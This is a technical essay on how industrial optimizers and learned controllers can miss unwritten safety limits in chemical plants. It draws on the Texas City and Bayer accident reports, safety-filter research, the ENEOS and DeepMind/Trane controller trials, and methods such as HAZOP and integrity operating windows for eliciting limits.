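The operators kept the level high to protect a furnace. Liquid from the bottom of the tower circulated through it, and running the tower dry could seriously damage it. The level tended to swing widely during startup. Operators told investigators that they often filled the tower past the instrument's range and switched the valve to manual, because this gave them better control and made losing the level less likely. Alarm records from the 19 startups fit this account, with the high-level alarm on for more than 50 hours and the low-level alarm for about five. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that the operators understood the risk of too little liquid but not the risk of too much.

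Veterans passed these practices on to newer colleagues. The control-room operator on duty that day could not recall a startup with the level as low as 50%, and he believed the tower was safe as long as the reading stayed on the scale. The instrument was also faulty, and at 1:04 p.m. it read 7.9 feet and falling when the liquid was at 158 feet. The habit alone had not caused an explosion in earlier startups, but it had got everyone used to running the tower without knowing how full it was.

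BP argued afterwards that following the procedure would have prevented the disaster, which is probably true because the procedure required operators to send liquid out of the tower to storage. The Board replied, in effect, that nobody had treated the procedure as binding for years. Managers certified it as accurate every year, although it didn't explain how to handle the swings in level. They also let operators mark steps "not applicable" without a management-of-change review.

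Neither the procedure nor the operators' habits supplied an upper limit on the level with an explanation of what would happen beyond it. BP's list of safe operating limits for the tower had a single entry, a maximum pressure of 70 psi, which was wrong because the company had lowered the allowable pressure to 40 psi in 2003. BP also had software for logging departures from operating limits and reporting them to managers, but nobody had entered a maximum level for this tower or switched on the reporting.

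An optimizer built from these documents would have had a pressure limit 75% too high and no maximum level for the tower. An optimizer trained to copy the operators would have learned to overfill the tower. Unsafe habits are a general problem for methods that learn from past decisions. Interviewing the operators would have revealed a real constraint, the minimum level that protects the furnace, along with a dangerous way of meeting it.

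The missing knowledge was available elsewhere. In 1994 operators had overfilled another tower in the same unit, and its relief valves had released a large amount of vapor. The distillation expert Henry Kister, whose work the U.S. Chemical Safety Board cites, had examined 900 case histories of tower malfunctions and found that half of the malfunctions at the tower base involved high liquid level. The tower in the accident had no interlock to cut off the feed when the level rose too far. An interlock with a working sensor would have protected the tower whatever the operators believed.

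### Bayer CropScience, 2008

An explosion that killed two operators at a Bayer CropScience plant in Institute, West Virginia, happened while staff were restarting a unit after replacing its control system. This makes it closer to the case of a new optimizer. The new Siemens system was ordinary control software that did not optimize anything, but the plant still had to transfer people's knowledge of running the unit to it.

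The unit made methomyl, an insecticide. Waste solvent containing leftover methomyl went to a vessel called the residue treater, where heat broke the methomyl down. This reaction gives off heat and speeds up as temperature and concentration rise. Operators were therefore supposed to put clean solvent in the vessel first, heat it to about 135 °C and only then let in the waste. The methomyl would then break down as it arrived, and its concentration would stay below about 0.5%. Interlocks kept the feed valve shut until the solvent was hot enough and circulating.

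On August 28, 2008, operators fed the waste into a nearly empty, unheated vessel. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011), the programmers of the new system had left the circulation interlock bypassed, and the operators bypassed the temperature interlock, as some of them were used to doing. Operators had explained the habit to investigators by saying that the heater was too weak to reach the required temperature, so they started the feed early and let the reaction supply the missing heat (Chemical Safety Board preliminary findings, April 2009). Bayer had never put the workaround through management of change.

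The switch to new software also made some of the operators' knowledge useless, because they knew the right settings as numbers on the old screens. The new system showed a vessel's contents as a total quantity instead of a percentage, and it gave the ratio of the two solvents as a different number. One operator told investigators that "we were pretty much guessing" at first. Operators attached conversion sheets to the console, but some of the sheets did not yet exist when the vessel exploded. Managers had decided against formal training for this unit because the operators had already used the Siemens system on a neighboring one.

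The solvent ratio did go wrong, so methomyl that should have crystallized stayed dissolved, and the waste going to the residue treater contained as much as 40% methomyl instead of the usual 22%. It is hard to say how much the new numbers contributed, because the U.S. Chemical Safety Board also found a broken cooling valve and a poorly tuned solvent column, either of which could upset the ratio. Laboratory results showed the excess methomyl before the explosion, but the staff were busy with other faults and did not review them.

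Some of the operators' unwritten knowledge was sound. With the residue treater's level control in automatic, liquid trickled out so slowly that the outlet pipe kept plugging, so they ran it in manual and emptied the vessel in bursts. Automating the vessel from the written procedure would have brought the plugging back.

The operators also relied on experience with the old vessel that no longer applied. Its vent used to clog, so they had learned to treat rising pressure as a sign that it needed flushing. When the pressure climbed that night, the control-room operator suspected a blocked vent and sent two colleagues to look, and both died. The vessel was new and had not run long enough for deposits to build up.

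### Why the incident record is hard to search

These reports show that plants lose track of limits in the ways that would matter for an optimizer. They contain no case of an optimizer or AI controller breaking a limit that operators would have respected, and three disasters are far too few to estimate a rate. There are also reasons to think the public record would show few such cases even if they were fairly common.

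Plants often fail to record near misses, let alone publish them. At Texas City, eight serious releases came from the same vent system between 1994 and 2004, and two of them caught fire. BP conducted three investigations of these releases according to one chapter of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's report, but none according to the report's summary. BP did not treat any of the 18 earlier startups as abnormal, although in two of them the pressure probably opened the relief valves. Engineers and supervisors said they were unaware of the deviations, even though the data were on the company's computers. An optimizer that ran a column slightly past an unwritten limit would probably cause many small events like these before a large one, and outsiders would hear only about the large one.

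Investigators also use other names for these causes. The cover of the Texas City report lists safety culture, regulatory oversight, process safety metrics and human factors as the key issues. The Richmond report lists safer design, damage reviews and the analysis of safeguards. A search for "optimizer" or "missing constraint" would probably find neither report. Software was involved in the Bayer accident, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Issues Report on 2008 Bayer CropScience Explosion* names the deliberate overriding of an interlock as a principal cause. A later summary by the agency does mention that the control board was not properly configured for the upgraded system, but as the last of four findings.

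Investigators have a good reason to file causes this way. The safety expert Trevor Kletz, quoted in the Texas City report, compared blaming accidents on human failing to blaming falls on gravity, which is true but doesn't help prevent them. The same could be said of blaming an optimizer for maximizing profit within the limits it was given. An investigator following Kletz's advice would ask who should have supplied the missing limit, then record the cause as "hazard analysis" or "management of change". That is probably the right diagnosis for the plant, but it makes such accidents very hard for anyone else to count.

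Slow damage also makes it harder to trace a planning model's part in an accident. At Richmond, 21 years passed between the removal of the hydrogen sulfide equipment and the fire. If a planning model had chosen the high-sulfur crudes in 1999, investigators in 2012 could have established its role only with the limits and prices that planners had entered 13 years earlier. A plant has little reason to keep those records after it has processed the crude.

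## How controllers enforce the limits they are given

A plant can cross a limit even when the optimizer has the correct value, because the model's predictions are imperfect and disturbances arrive between decisions. Control engineers have several methods for keeping a plant within its listed limits. Some of these methods come with mathematical guarantees, which vary considerably in strength and apply only to the listed limits.

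### Hard and soft limits

A predictive controller plans several moves ahead. Let s be the state of the plant (its levels, temperatures and so on) and u the controller's moves. From the present state s₀, the controller chooses moves u₀, u₁, … to maximize profit over the next N steps, subject to

sₖ₊₁ = Asₖ + Buₖ and g(sₖ₊₁) ≤ 0 for every step k from 0 to N − 1.

The equation is a simple model of the plant. A describes how the state changes without control moves, and B describes how it responds to them. The controller makes only the first planned move, then takes new measurements and solves the problem again.

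These limits are hard, meaning that the solver rejects any plan that would break one according to the model. If a disturbance has pushed the column so far over a limit that no move can bring it back in one step, every plan breaks the limit and the solver returns none. Engineers therefore often soften the limits on temperatures, levels and purities. They replace g(s) ≤ 0 with g(s) ≤ ξ, where the slack ξ is zero or positive, and subtract a penalty wξ from the profit. Limits on valves stay hard, since a valve can't open past 100%.

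Whether a soft limit holds depends on the penalty weight w. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) proves a version of the standard result that if w is larger than the biggest multiplier in the hard problem, the soft problem gives the same answer whenever the hard problem has one. In the earlier example, the limit x + y ≤ 40 had a multiplier of 40 at the first set of prices. With a penalty of 50 per unit, the optimizer stays at (20, 20). With a penalty of 30, it goes to (20, 30), because each unit over the limit earns 40, which is more than the penalty. If both prices double, the multiplier doubles too, and a penalty of 50 is no longer enough. A weight that an engineer chose years ago may therefore hold the limit only while profits are low. Squaring the slack doesn't help, because the penalty for a small violation is then close to zero. With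 a penalty of 50ξ² at the original prices, the optimizer goes over the limit by 0.4.

### Margins and chance constraints

A chance constraint is one way to choose the size of the back-off between a setpoint and a limit. Bloor and colleagues write it as

P[sₜ ∈ Sₜ] ≥ 1 − δₜ,

which means that at each time t the state must lie in the safe region Sₜ with a probability of at least 1 − δₜ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the furnace tubes have a limit of 600 °C and that their temperature varies around its setpoint in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4 °C. If δ is 5%, the margin must be 1.645 standard deviations, which puts the setpoint at about 593 °C. If δ is 0.1%, the margin is 3.09 standard deviations and the setpoint is about 588 °C.

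With one reading a minute, even a δ of 0.1% allows an average of 1.4 minutes a day above the limit. An engineer who doesn't know how the errors are related would need a δ of about 0.0035%, which is 5% divided by 1,440 readings a day, to guarantee that the chance of any violation during the day stays below 5%. Errors that rare are very hard to estimate from data. Working with simulated robots, Kushwaha and Biron had too little data for any finite margin to give such a guarantee over a whole run.

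A more basic problem was that their margins often failed to cover the model's errors. They first set each margin to cover about 95% of the errors in data from one controller, but median coverage was only 31% when newly trained controllers flew a simulated drone along a path. The original controller had made nearly the same move every time it met the same state, so the fitting method could not separate the effect of the move from the effect of the state. The model even got the direction of the effect wrong for one of the drone's four motors. Kushwaha and Biron largely fixed this by varying the moves at random by much larger amounts while collecting data, which raised median coverage on the drone tasks to between 88% and 96%. Records from operators who always respond to a rising level in the same way presumably have the same weakness, and few plant managers would agree to fix it by moving valves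 at random.

A margin on a listed limit may not protect an unlisted one. In the worked example, the optimizer was not given the operators' rule, x + 2y ≤ 50, and went to (20, 20), where x + 2y is 60. If engineers lower the feed limit from 20 to 18 as a precaution, the optimizer moves to (18, 22), which worsens the violation by raising x + 2y to 62. A margin of 5 on x + y would happen to satisfy the rule, but engineers unaware of the rule would not know to widen that margin.

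### Limits that hold on average

Reinforcement learning usually handles limits through a constrained Markov decision process. Here the designer defines a reward r for each step and a separate cost c, which might be 1 whenever the furnace is too hot and 0 otherwise. The controller's policy π, the rule that turns a state into a move, must solve

maximize E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ κ.

E means the average over many runs, γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later steps less weight, and κ is the violation budget. Most algorithms turn this into a problem without constraints by maximizing

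E[Σ γᵗrₜ] − λ(E[Σ γᵗcₜ] − κ).

This expression is called the Lagrangian. Training alternates between improving the policy for the current λ and adjusting λ, which rises when the cost is over budget and falls when it is under. A simpler method fixes λ in advance, but the designer has to guess a good value.

The budget applies to an average. If it allows ten minutes a month above a furnace's temperature limit, it can be met with brief, harmless excursions or with a single two-hour excursion each year that ruptures a tube. Bloor and colleagues call this statistical safety and contrast it with hard safety, in which the controller meets the limit at every step. They also separate safety during training, while the controller is still trying out actions, from safety in deployment. Process plants typically need hard safety in both phases, whereas standard constrained methods mainly provide statistical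 safety after training.

Kushwaha and Biron's experiments show both gaps. They trained one learner with a Lagrangian penalty and a violation budget of 1% of steps. After training, it still broke a limit in 3.6% and 9.6% of runs on two tasks of balancing a pole on a cart. While learning to fly a drone in two dimensions, it committed 24.5 violations per 1,000 steps, against 5.7 for a learner behind a safety filter. Even 5.7 would be far too many on a real column, which is a good reason to train on a simulator.

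### Filters that replace unsafe actions

A safety filter sits between the controller and the plant. It passes a safe action through unchanged and replaces an unsafe one with the nearest safe alternative. If û is the action that the controller proposes, a predictive safety filter solves

minimize ‖û − u₀‖² subject to the model, the limits at every step, and s_N ∈ S_f.

S_f is a set of states from which the plant can stay safe indefinitely. Requiring the plan to end in S_f prevents the filter from approving a move that is safe for the next few minutes but leaves no safe way to continue. If the model is exact, there are no disturbances and the starting point is safe, the filter can then always find another safe plan, whatever move the controller sends it.

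Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, tested safety filters on a simulation of a standard laboratory process with four linked water tanks. Every water level had to stay between 0 and 20. They added random noise to a conventional controller's commands to make them unsafe, and did 100 runs of 100 steps for each setup. Without a filter, violations occurred in about 2% of steps at low noise, 41% at medium noise and 49% at high noise. The rate reached 94% when they replaced the controller with a command that held the inputs at their maximum for the first half of the run. A conventional predictive filter, a neural network, and their own filter, which learns the coefficients of an optimization problem by trial and error, each reduced violations to zero in every setup.

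The tanks were an easy case because the conventional filter had a correct linear model of them. For a cart moving back and forth while balancing a pole, its model was only an approximation. At one noise level, the system broke a limit in 23% of steps without the filter and 68% with it. At the highest noise level, the solver found no feasible plan and the filter stopped working. Yin and colleagues attribute such failures to the filter's short horizon. Their learned filter had no violations in these tests, though the safety certificate they derive for it assumes a linear system.

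Every filter also needs a safe state that the system can reach. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) describes a filter that simulates the future and allows an action only if a simulated car can still reach a known safe state.

The method works because a stopped car is safe. Stopping is also the usual fallback for a chemical plant, but the plant then has to be restarted, and the explosions at Texas City and Institute both happened during restarts.

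Kushwaha and Biron use a different kind of filter, a control barrier function, which looks only one step ahead. If d is the distance to a limit, the next state must satisfy

dₜ₊₁ ≥ (1 − η)dₜ,

where η is a number between 0 and 1. With η = 0.2, a liquid level 10 cm below its limit may rise to 8 cm below it in the next step, but no closer. The level can approach the limit but never cross it, as long as the margin covers the model's errors and the equipment is strong enough to make the correction. When they made a simulated drone 5% heavier, it broke its altitude floor in every run, because its motors had too little thrust to spare. Giving the filter a far more accurate model made no difference. A plant would have the same problem if a cooling valve was already wide open.

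### A complete list against a strong guarantee

In the same experiments, the filter for the three-dimensional drone tasks covered only some of the limits that the benchmark scored. For path following, it had only the altitude floor, with no limits on speed or tilt. Kushwaha and Biron compared the filter with a learner that had no safety method and another that had a Lagrangian penalty covering every limit.

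| Task and measure | Filter with some of the limits | No safety method | Penalty with all the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hovering: runs that broke a limit on the filter's list | 0% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Hovering: steps that broke any limit | 6.3% | 7.0% | 0% |
| Path following: runs that broke a limit on the filter's list | 0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Path following: steps that broke any limit | 12.6% | 12.2% | 0% |

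The filter enforced every limit on its list, but across all the limits, including those missing from its list, it did about as well as no safety method. The penalty offers a much weaker guarantee in theory, but it did better because its list was complete. The percentages come from simulated drones and are not evidence about refineries, but the pattern follows from how the methods work.

Two crude columns could have the same model, prices and listed limits, even though running hot and heavily loaded clogs the furnace tubes in only one of them. Until the damage shows up in some measurement, every method in this section would send both columns the same commands, because nothing in its calculation distinguishes them. No method can therefore guarantee that it will protect the tubes that are prone to clogging.

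Testing the finished controller still depends on someone having written down the limits. Kushwaha and Biron also propose a certificate that requires no trust in the model. They fix the controller, do 300 fresh runs and count the unsafe ones. If there are at most eight, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate of unsafe runs is no more than 5%. But they had to define "unsafe" before counting, and they defined it as breaking a limit on the filter's list.

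### The ENEOS Materials column

The butadiene column at Yokkaichi, Japan, is the best-documented case of a learned controller running part of a chemical plant. Yokogawa and JSR, which then owned the plant, began the project in August 2020, according to their joint statement on the first trial (Yokogawa, 2022). The companies built the training simulator from the column's design information. Engineers then checked the trained controller's choices against past operating data, including data from when problems occurred, and against live data. They also asked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions.

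After the six months in advisory mode, the controller ran the column by itself for 35 days, from January 17 to February 21, 2022. According to Control Global, nobody took over manually and the column made no off-spec product. The controller resumed operation after a maintenance shutdown, and ENEOS Materials formally adopted it in March 2023. In the year after the trial, it handled daily changes in feedstock and seasonal temperature swings of about 40 °C, and the company reports no model-related problems since.

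The steam saving of about 40% is relative to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, according to a Yokogawa footnote, and not to the whole plant's use. It is also a comparison with manual operation, not with another automatic controller. A gain this large could mean that the software has crossed a limit that operators were respecting, but there is also a harmless explanation. Plant staff quoted in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* point out that a person can't operate two valves at the same time, whereas the controller can.

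The sources describe the limits only in outline. A case summary from Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency describes an output range that matches the equipment's allowable safety specifications. Plant staff say the controller works within 5% of the target level. Control Global mentions rule-based limits but doesn't list them. These accounts are consistent with a controller that has the column's documented limits. They don't show whether anyone asked the operators about undocumented ones, though the operators had a chance to object during the six months of review.

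Operators still had doubts after those six months. During the 35-day run, operators phoned a member of the plant's staff several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Yokogawa's account attributes the calls to nerves and says that operators are now comfortable with the system. That may well be right, given the four years that followed. But an operator's surprise is one of the few signs of an unwritten limit that a plant can get before damage occurs, so it would be useful to know which valve movements prompted the calls.

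The accounts also disagree on whether the model was changed, which affects how much the long run proves. Yokogawa's 2023 statement lists as a benefit that the same model stayed in use after modifications during a maintenance shutdown. The later interview describes a new, more stable version that started in April 2022, after a scheduled shutdown. These could be different shutdowns, or "the same model" could include a revised one. If engineers did revise the model, the long run is partly evidence of good maintenance by people who knew the column.

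In a newer deployment, operators still make the decision. Evonik reported in November 2026 that its COMPAS software recommends settings to operators at plants in Marl, Germany, and Antwerp, Belgium, and has cut steam use per unit of product by about 6%. According to the article, operators often keep a margin to be sure of product quality, which uses extra energy, and the software finds settings that better balance quality and energy use. Like the "safety cushion" that predictive control removes, this margin may also have protected something other than product quality.

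### Can interlocks make up for a missing limit?

Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials told Control Global that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". There were also alarms and interlocks, and operators could switch the controller off. This may answer much of the worry about unwritten limits. If an independent device will shut the plant down before anything terrible happens, perhaps the optimizer's list of limits doesn't have to be complete.

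The Japanese government makes a version of this argument in *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), from the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes. Under the guidelines, a machine-learning system may not need to meet any safety requirement of its own if independent safety systems already protect the plant. The guidelines use the Yokkaichi project as a practical example. The project's leaders at Yokogawa and the plant had earlier served together on the committee that drew up guidelines of this kind.

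An interlock works whatever caused the optimizer's mistake, so nobody has to foresee the mistake. It is simple enough to test, and engineers have established standards for how reliable it must be. A working interlock would have protected the tower at Texas City.

But an interlock protects only against a hazard that somebody foresaw, even if nobody foresaw the mistake that causes it, and hazards that come from combinations of variables are easy to miss. In the worked example, suppose one interlock trips when x exceeds 25 and another when y exceeds 35. The optimizer's solution of (20, 20) trips neither, although it breaks the operators' rule on x + 2y.

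Interlocks sometimes fail, and an optimizer can change how often the plant relies on them. The Liaison Council's guidelines give an average failure probability of between 1% and 10% each time a safety device is needed, for devices at the lowest standard safety integrity level, a rating of reliability. If an interlock fails 2% of the times it is needed, and operators let the plant reach the trip point once every ten years, the interlock will fail to stop an accident about once in 500 years. If an optimizer without the operators' limit takes the plant there once a year, that becomes once in 50 years with the same interlock. A steady controller could also reduce the number of trips, as the ENEOS one may have done. People can also switch interlocks off, as they did at Institute.

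Slow damage is the hardest case for the argument. An interlock compares a current measurement with a fixed limit, but corrosion and fatigue build up over months or years of operation. Suppose a pipe can safely lose 3 mm of metal and normally loses 0.1 mm a year. If a new optimizer raises the rate to 0.4 mm a year, the pipe's remaining life falls from 30 years to 7.5, even if no temperature or pressure ever reaches a trip point. The pipe at Richmond thinned for years in much this way.

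Engineers may not know where to set a limit. The Fire and Disaster Management Agency's summaries describe a project by the engineering company JGC to predict corrosion in pipes. Before the project, people did not understand how fluctuations in operating conditions affected corrosion well enough to tell how far it was progressing across the plant. JGC's system estimates the corrosion rate from operating data and past thickness measurements, then warns maintenance engineers so that they can change the operation or replace the pipe. An optimizer could also use such a prediction as a limit, which would be more useful against slow damage than another trip.

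The Liaison Council's guidelines also call for safeguards beyond interlocks. For software that optimizes operation, they recommend restricting its output to the equipment's safe range and warn that pushing conditions to the limit may make the plant less stable. They ask operators to check that raw materials, such as the type of crude, stay within the range the designers assumed. They also require management of change, even after tests have shown the software to be reliable. For the crude column, the management-of-change review would be the time to ask which kinds of damage the interlocks can't detect and whether the optimizer has a limit for each.

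## Getting operators to state their limits

The people who run a plant know many of the limits that its optimizer lacks, but they may not be able to list them on request. The best-documented attempt to get such a list comes from trials in which Google, its AI laboratory DeepMind and the building-controls company Trane put a learned controller in charge of the cooling plants at two sites. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the trials. One plant cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other cooled a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

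### The DeepMind and Trane trials

A cooling plant of this type chills water for the building and releases the heat outside through cooling towers. Every five minutes the controller chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps running. It generated up to 100,000 combinations that met the limits on the settings. Neural networks then predicted each combination's energy use and its effect on temperatures, flows and other readings that also had limits. The controller discarded any combination predicted to break one of these limits and usually picked the most energy-efficient of the rest.

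Each trial lasted three months, and one ran from July to November 2021. The new controller and Trane's rule-based one ran the plant on alternate days, and the researchers compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The new controller saved about 9% of the energy at one site and 13% at the other.

Before the trials, the team worked with Trane and the facility managers to list every limit the controller had to stay within. The managers could tell whether a particular situation broke a limit, but they found it very hard to list all the limits in advance. They had never needed to state them mathematically. After many discussions, the list had 59 limits on settings and 24 on readings.

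One of the limits on a temperature t had this form:

t ≤ min(h₃, 3 + max(h₁, min(l₁, l₁ + (h₁ − l₁)(o₁ − l₂)/(h₂ − l₂))))

The other symbols are measurements and values the managers chose. The innermost expression is a straight line, and the min and max around it cut the line off at both ends. So the permitted temperature seems to vary between two levels as the reading o₁ changes, with a tolerance of 3 degrees and an overall cap. A manager might recognize a breach at a glance without being able to state the limit.

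Even a simple limit can depend on a detail that nobody thinks to mention. The supply water had an upper limit of 45 °F, measured by a master sensor. Sometimes a chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the master, so the controller set the chiller to 47 °F and the master then read 45 °F. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, and it is one if the master sensor is accurate. But if the master sensor reads low, the water is warmer than the managers intended, even though the plant meets the written limit.

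The first list was too strict in places. Sometimes the limits conflicted and left no permitted combination of settings. The controller then handed the plant back to Trane's rules while engineers looked for the conflict. The team also regularly compared the two controllers' decisions, and several times found the old controller doing something the new one would have done if its limits had allowed it. Both controllers kept breaking some of the limits on readings. In each case the team worked with Trane to correct the list.

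A missing limit gives no such signal, because it leaves the new controller with more permitted combinations. It also lets the new controller do things the old one never did, but that is also how the new controller saved energy. For example, it often sent colder water to the chillers' condensers than the old controller did, which used more power in the cooling towers but saved more in the chillers. In a log of decisions, a clever saving looks the same as a breach of an unlisted limit, although an auditor who compares the two controllers for this purpose may be able to tell them apart. A team that corrects its list only when something goes visibly wrong will therefore mostly loosen it.

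### Hazard studies with guide words

Plants had ways of drawing out limits long before they had learned controllers. The most widely used is probably the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, one of several methods that the American process safety rule accepts for its required hazard study. It works like this:

1. A team divides the plant's drawings into sections, called nodes, and states what each is supposed to do.
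2. At each node, the team combines guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" with variables such as flow and temperature. Each combination, such as "more temperature", is a deviation.
3. For each deviation, the team asks what could cause it, what would happen next and what safeguards the plant has.
4. If the safeguards look too weak, the team recommends a change and makes someone responsible for it.

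When the team considers "more temperature" at the crude column's furnace, they should identify carbon buildup in the tubes. They might then record a high-temperature alarm as the safeguard and move on. An engineer setting the optimizer's limit would still have to find out what temperature to use.

The method handles one deviation at a time, so it tends to miss limits on combinations. In the worked example, the operators' rule was x + 2y ≤ 50, where x is the increase in feed and y the increase in furnace temperature. "More flow" and "more temperature" may each look harmless when the other variable is at its normal value. With five variables and four guide words, a team has 20 deviations to discuss at each node. Discussing every pair of deviations in two different variables would add another 160.

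Guide words also describe departures from normal operation, so a team using them can miss damage that an optimizer causes within the range everyone considers normal. In the earlier example of trays that slowly shake loose, the better controller held the vapor flow at 98 every day instead of 92. Since the column floods only at 100, a team might not think of 98 as "more flow."

The results also depend on who is in the room. At Richmond, where no metallurgist took part, the team overlooked corrosion.

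### Written upper and lower limits

Another source is the written safe upper and lower limits that the American rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, requires for processes that hold more than a set quantity of certain hazardous chemicals. An engineer would look up the documented range of each variable that the optimizer can affect and enter it. This method takes the least work of those here, since the plant should already have the documents. If nobody routinely checks optimizer configurations against the safety information, as seems likely, it would also have caught a gap in many of them.

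The method is only as good as the documents, which at Texas City had the wrong pressure limit and no maximum level.

Separate ranges for each variable also can't express a limit on a combination of variables. Suppose the rule is x + 2y ≤ 50, where x is the feed increase and y is the temperature increase. A feed increase of 20 is safe if the temperature stays low enough, and a temperature increase of 25 is safe if the feed does not increase. If the documents give 20 and 25 as the upper limits, each number is correct on its own, but the optimizer can still choose x = 20 and y = 20, which makes x + 2y equal 60.

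The engineer could instead choose separate limits that are safe in every combination, such as x ≤ 20 and y ≤ 15. At the first set of prices this costs nothing, because (20, 15) is already the best safe setting. At the second set, where profit is 40x + 100y, the best safe setting is (0, 25), which earns 2,500, but the separate limits hold the plant to 2,300. Someone will eventually notice the lost 200 and ask for a higher temperature limit, and by then people may have forgotten why the limit was set lower.

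### Integrity operating windows

Corrosion engineers set integrity operating windows by working back from the damage to the variables that cause it. Inspectioneering (2005) describes deriving the windows from a catalog called the "99 Diseases of Hydrocarbon Process Equipment". The American Petroleum Institute (API) later set out the approach in its Recommended Practice 584. GlobalSpec, a site that sells standards, dates the first edition to May 2014 and the latest to December 2021.

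Davis, in *Implementing an ‘Integrity Operating Window’ Program*, describes eight steps. He works for Mistras, a company that sells such services.

1. Specialists identify every way the process could damage the equipment, given what the equipment is made of, and define the limits for each kind of damage.
2. They rank the possible failures by likelihood and consequence.
3. They check which alarms and readings would reveal that the plant had crossed a limit.
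4. They classify each limit as critical, standard or informational.
5. They document the limit and the correct response to crossing it.
6. The plant trains its staff.
7. It connects the limits with its operations, maintenance and data-management software.
8. It later reviews whether each limit is working.

This method can find a limit that no operator knows about, because it relies on metallurgy as well as experience. For the pipe at Richmond, the specialists would have started with hot carbon steel and sulfur, a combination that causes sulfidation. Davis gives a similar example, in which a change in the sulfur content of crude causes damage where the integrity group had not expected it.

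But the windows cover only variables that affect the condition of the equipment, so a rule that stops a drain line from plugging might not qualify. The standard also leaves some kinds of damage to design or procedures. For example, chlorides can crack stainless steel equipment at low points during startup, and plants prevent this by draining and drying the equipment first. If an optimizer started and stopped equipment more often, the plant would rely more on that procedure, but this change would not show up in any window.

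Standard limits are awkward to enter in an optimizer because the harm depends on how long they are exceeded. Davis's example is a high temperature on the surface of a furnace tube, which could eventually make the tube fail. Most optimizers check a limit at each moment, so entering this one as a fixed cap rules out short, harmless excursions. If the limit exists only as an alert, which Davis says can be as little as an email, the optimizer may run the furnace above it for weeks. It would be better to constrain the total time spent above the limit, but someone would have to decide how many hours the tube can take.

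The list also needs upkeep. Hall (2024), in *Managing an IOW Implementation Program from Development to Sustainment*, observes that plants often define the windows but don't fully manage them, and that those that do manage them don't keep it up. Davis warns that the integrity group may not hear about changes to the process. In his AIChE article, Jerold Danis adds that staff may be tempted to drop a window if inspectors find no damage, even though the window may have prevented it.

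Davis wants the results used at every stage from purchasing onward, which would include the planning model that selects crude. But neither his seventh step nor any of Danis's ten steps mentions entering the limits in planning or control software. Neither author says how many limits a typical review adds, so it is hard to judge how much work entering them would take.

### Interviews about past incidents

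Interviews using the critical decision method start with an event the interviewee experienced. The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed the method in the 1980s, partly by interviewing fire commanders. The idea is that experts often can't explain their rules in the abstract but can describe a particular event in great detail.

An interviewer asks an operator to choose an incident in which experience made a difference, and to tell the story without interruption. They then build a timeline together and mark each point where the operator made a decision or came to see the situation differently. The interviewer goes back over those points, asking what the operator noticed, expected and wanted to avoid. Finally, the interviewer asks hypothetical questions, such as whether the operator would have done the same with less feed in the column, or what a newcomer would have missed.

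For example, operators who reduce the heat whenever crude comes from one particular tank might never think to mention it when asked to list their limits. But if they are asked about the worst night they can remember, one of them might describe the time water from that tank flashed to steam in the column. The last set of questions then draws out details an engineer can use, such as how much heat would have been safe and whether other tanks ever carry water.

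Accident investigators used much the same method to learn why operators overfilled the tower at Texas City and bypassed the interlock at Institute. Interviews before the accidents might have revealed the same facts, although operators may be less willing to admit bypassing an interlock to an interviewer who works for their manager.

An incident interview can't reveal a limit that the plant has never come near. It also records operators' mistaken beliefs, such as the belief at Texas City that a high liquid level was safe. An interviewer should therefore check operators' claims with an engineer who knows the equipment, particularly claims that something is safe.

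There seems to be no published trial comparing how many limits each of these methods finds at the same plant. The existing measured comparisons are between algorithms that learn limits by asking questions.

### Learning limits from yes-or-no answers

The facility managers in the cooling trials could judge a situation when they saw it. Constraint acquisition uses this ability. In its active form, software shows a person examples one at a time, asks whether each is acceptable, and infers the constraints from the answers. Simonis (2026), in *Learning Size Independent Constraint Models from Input Data*, describes the assumed user as someone who knows the problem but can't express its constraints directly.

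The method finds a single threshold very efficiently. Suppose the true limit for the crude column's furnace is 367 °C, and an operator knows that the furnace runs into trouble somewhere between 350 and 380 °C. Each of the software's questions is about the midpoint of the remaining range.

| Question | Is this temperature safe? | Answer | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 365.0 °C | Yes | 365.0 to 380.0 |
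| 2 | 372.5 °C | No | 365.0 to 372.5 |
| 3 | 368.8 °C | No | 365.0 to 368.8 |
| 4 | 366.9 °C | Yes | 366.9 to 368.8 |
| 5 | 367.8 °C | No | 366.9 to 367.8 |
| 6 | 367.3 °C | No | 366.9 to 367.3 |

Each answer halves the range, so after six questions it is 30/2⁶, or about 0.47 degrees, wide. Going up in steps of half a degree could take about 60 questions. (A real operator probably can't tell 366.9 from 367.3 °C, so it would be sensible to stop after the fourth question.)

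The number of questions rises quickly when variables interact. Under x + 2y ≤ 50, the highest safe temperature depends on the feed rate. If the limit is known to be a straight line, the software can find the threshold at two feed rates and draw the line, which takes about 12 questions. If the shape is unknown, the software might have to find the threshold at ten feed rates, which takes 60 questions. Adding a third variable, also at ten levels, would raise the total to 600.

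The software also has to find out which variables interact. The refinery controller that Vargan and colleagues studied handles 47 variables, which make 1,081 pairs and 16,215 groups of three. Bessiere, Carbonnel and colleagues (2020), in *Partial Queries for Constraint Acquisition*, prove that if each variable can take more than two values, the number of questions needed to learn simple relations such as "greater than" or "not equal to" must, in the worst case, grow with the square of the number of variables. Roughly, this is because each pair may or may not have its own rule. With 1,081 pairs, there are 2¹⁰⁸¹ possible lists of rules, and a yes-or-no answer can at best rule out half of them.

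#### How QuAcq works

Bessiere and colleagues' algorithm, QuAcq, starts with a list of every constraint that might apply. It then repeats these steps:
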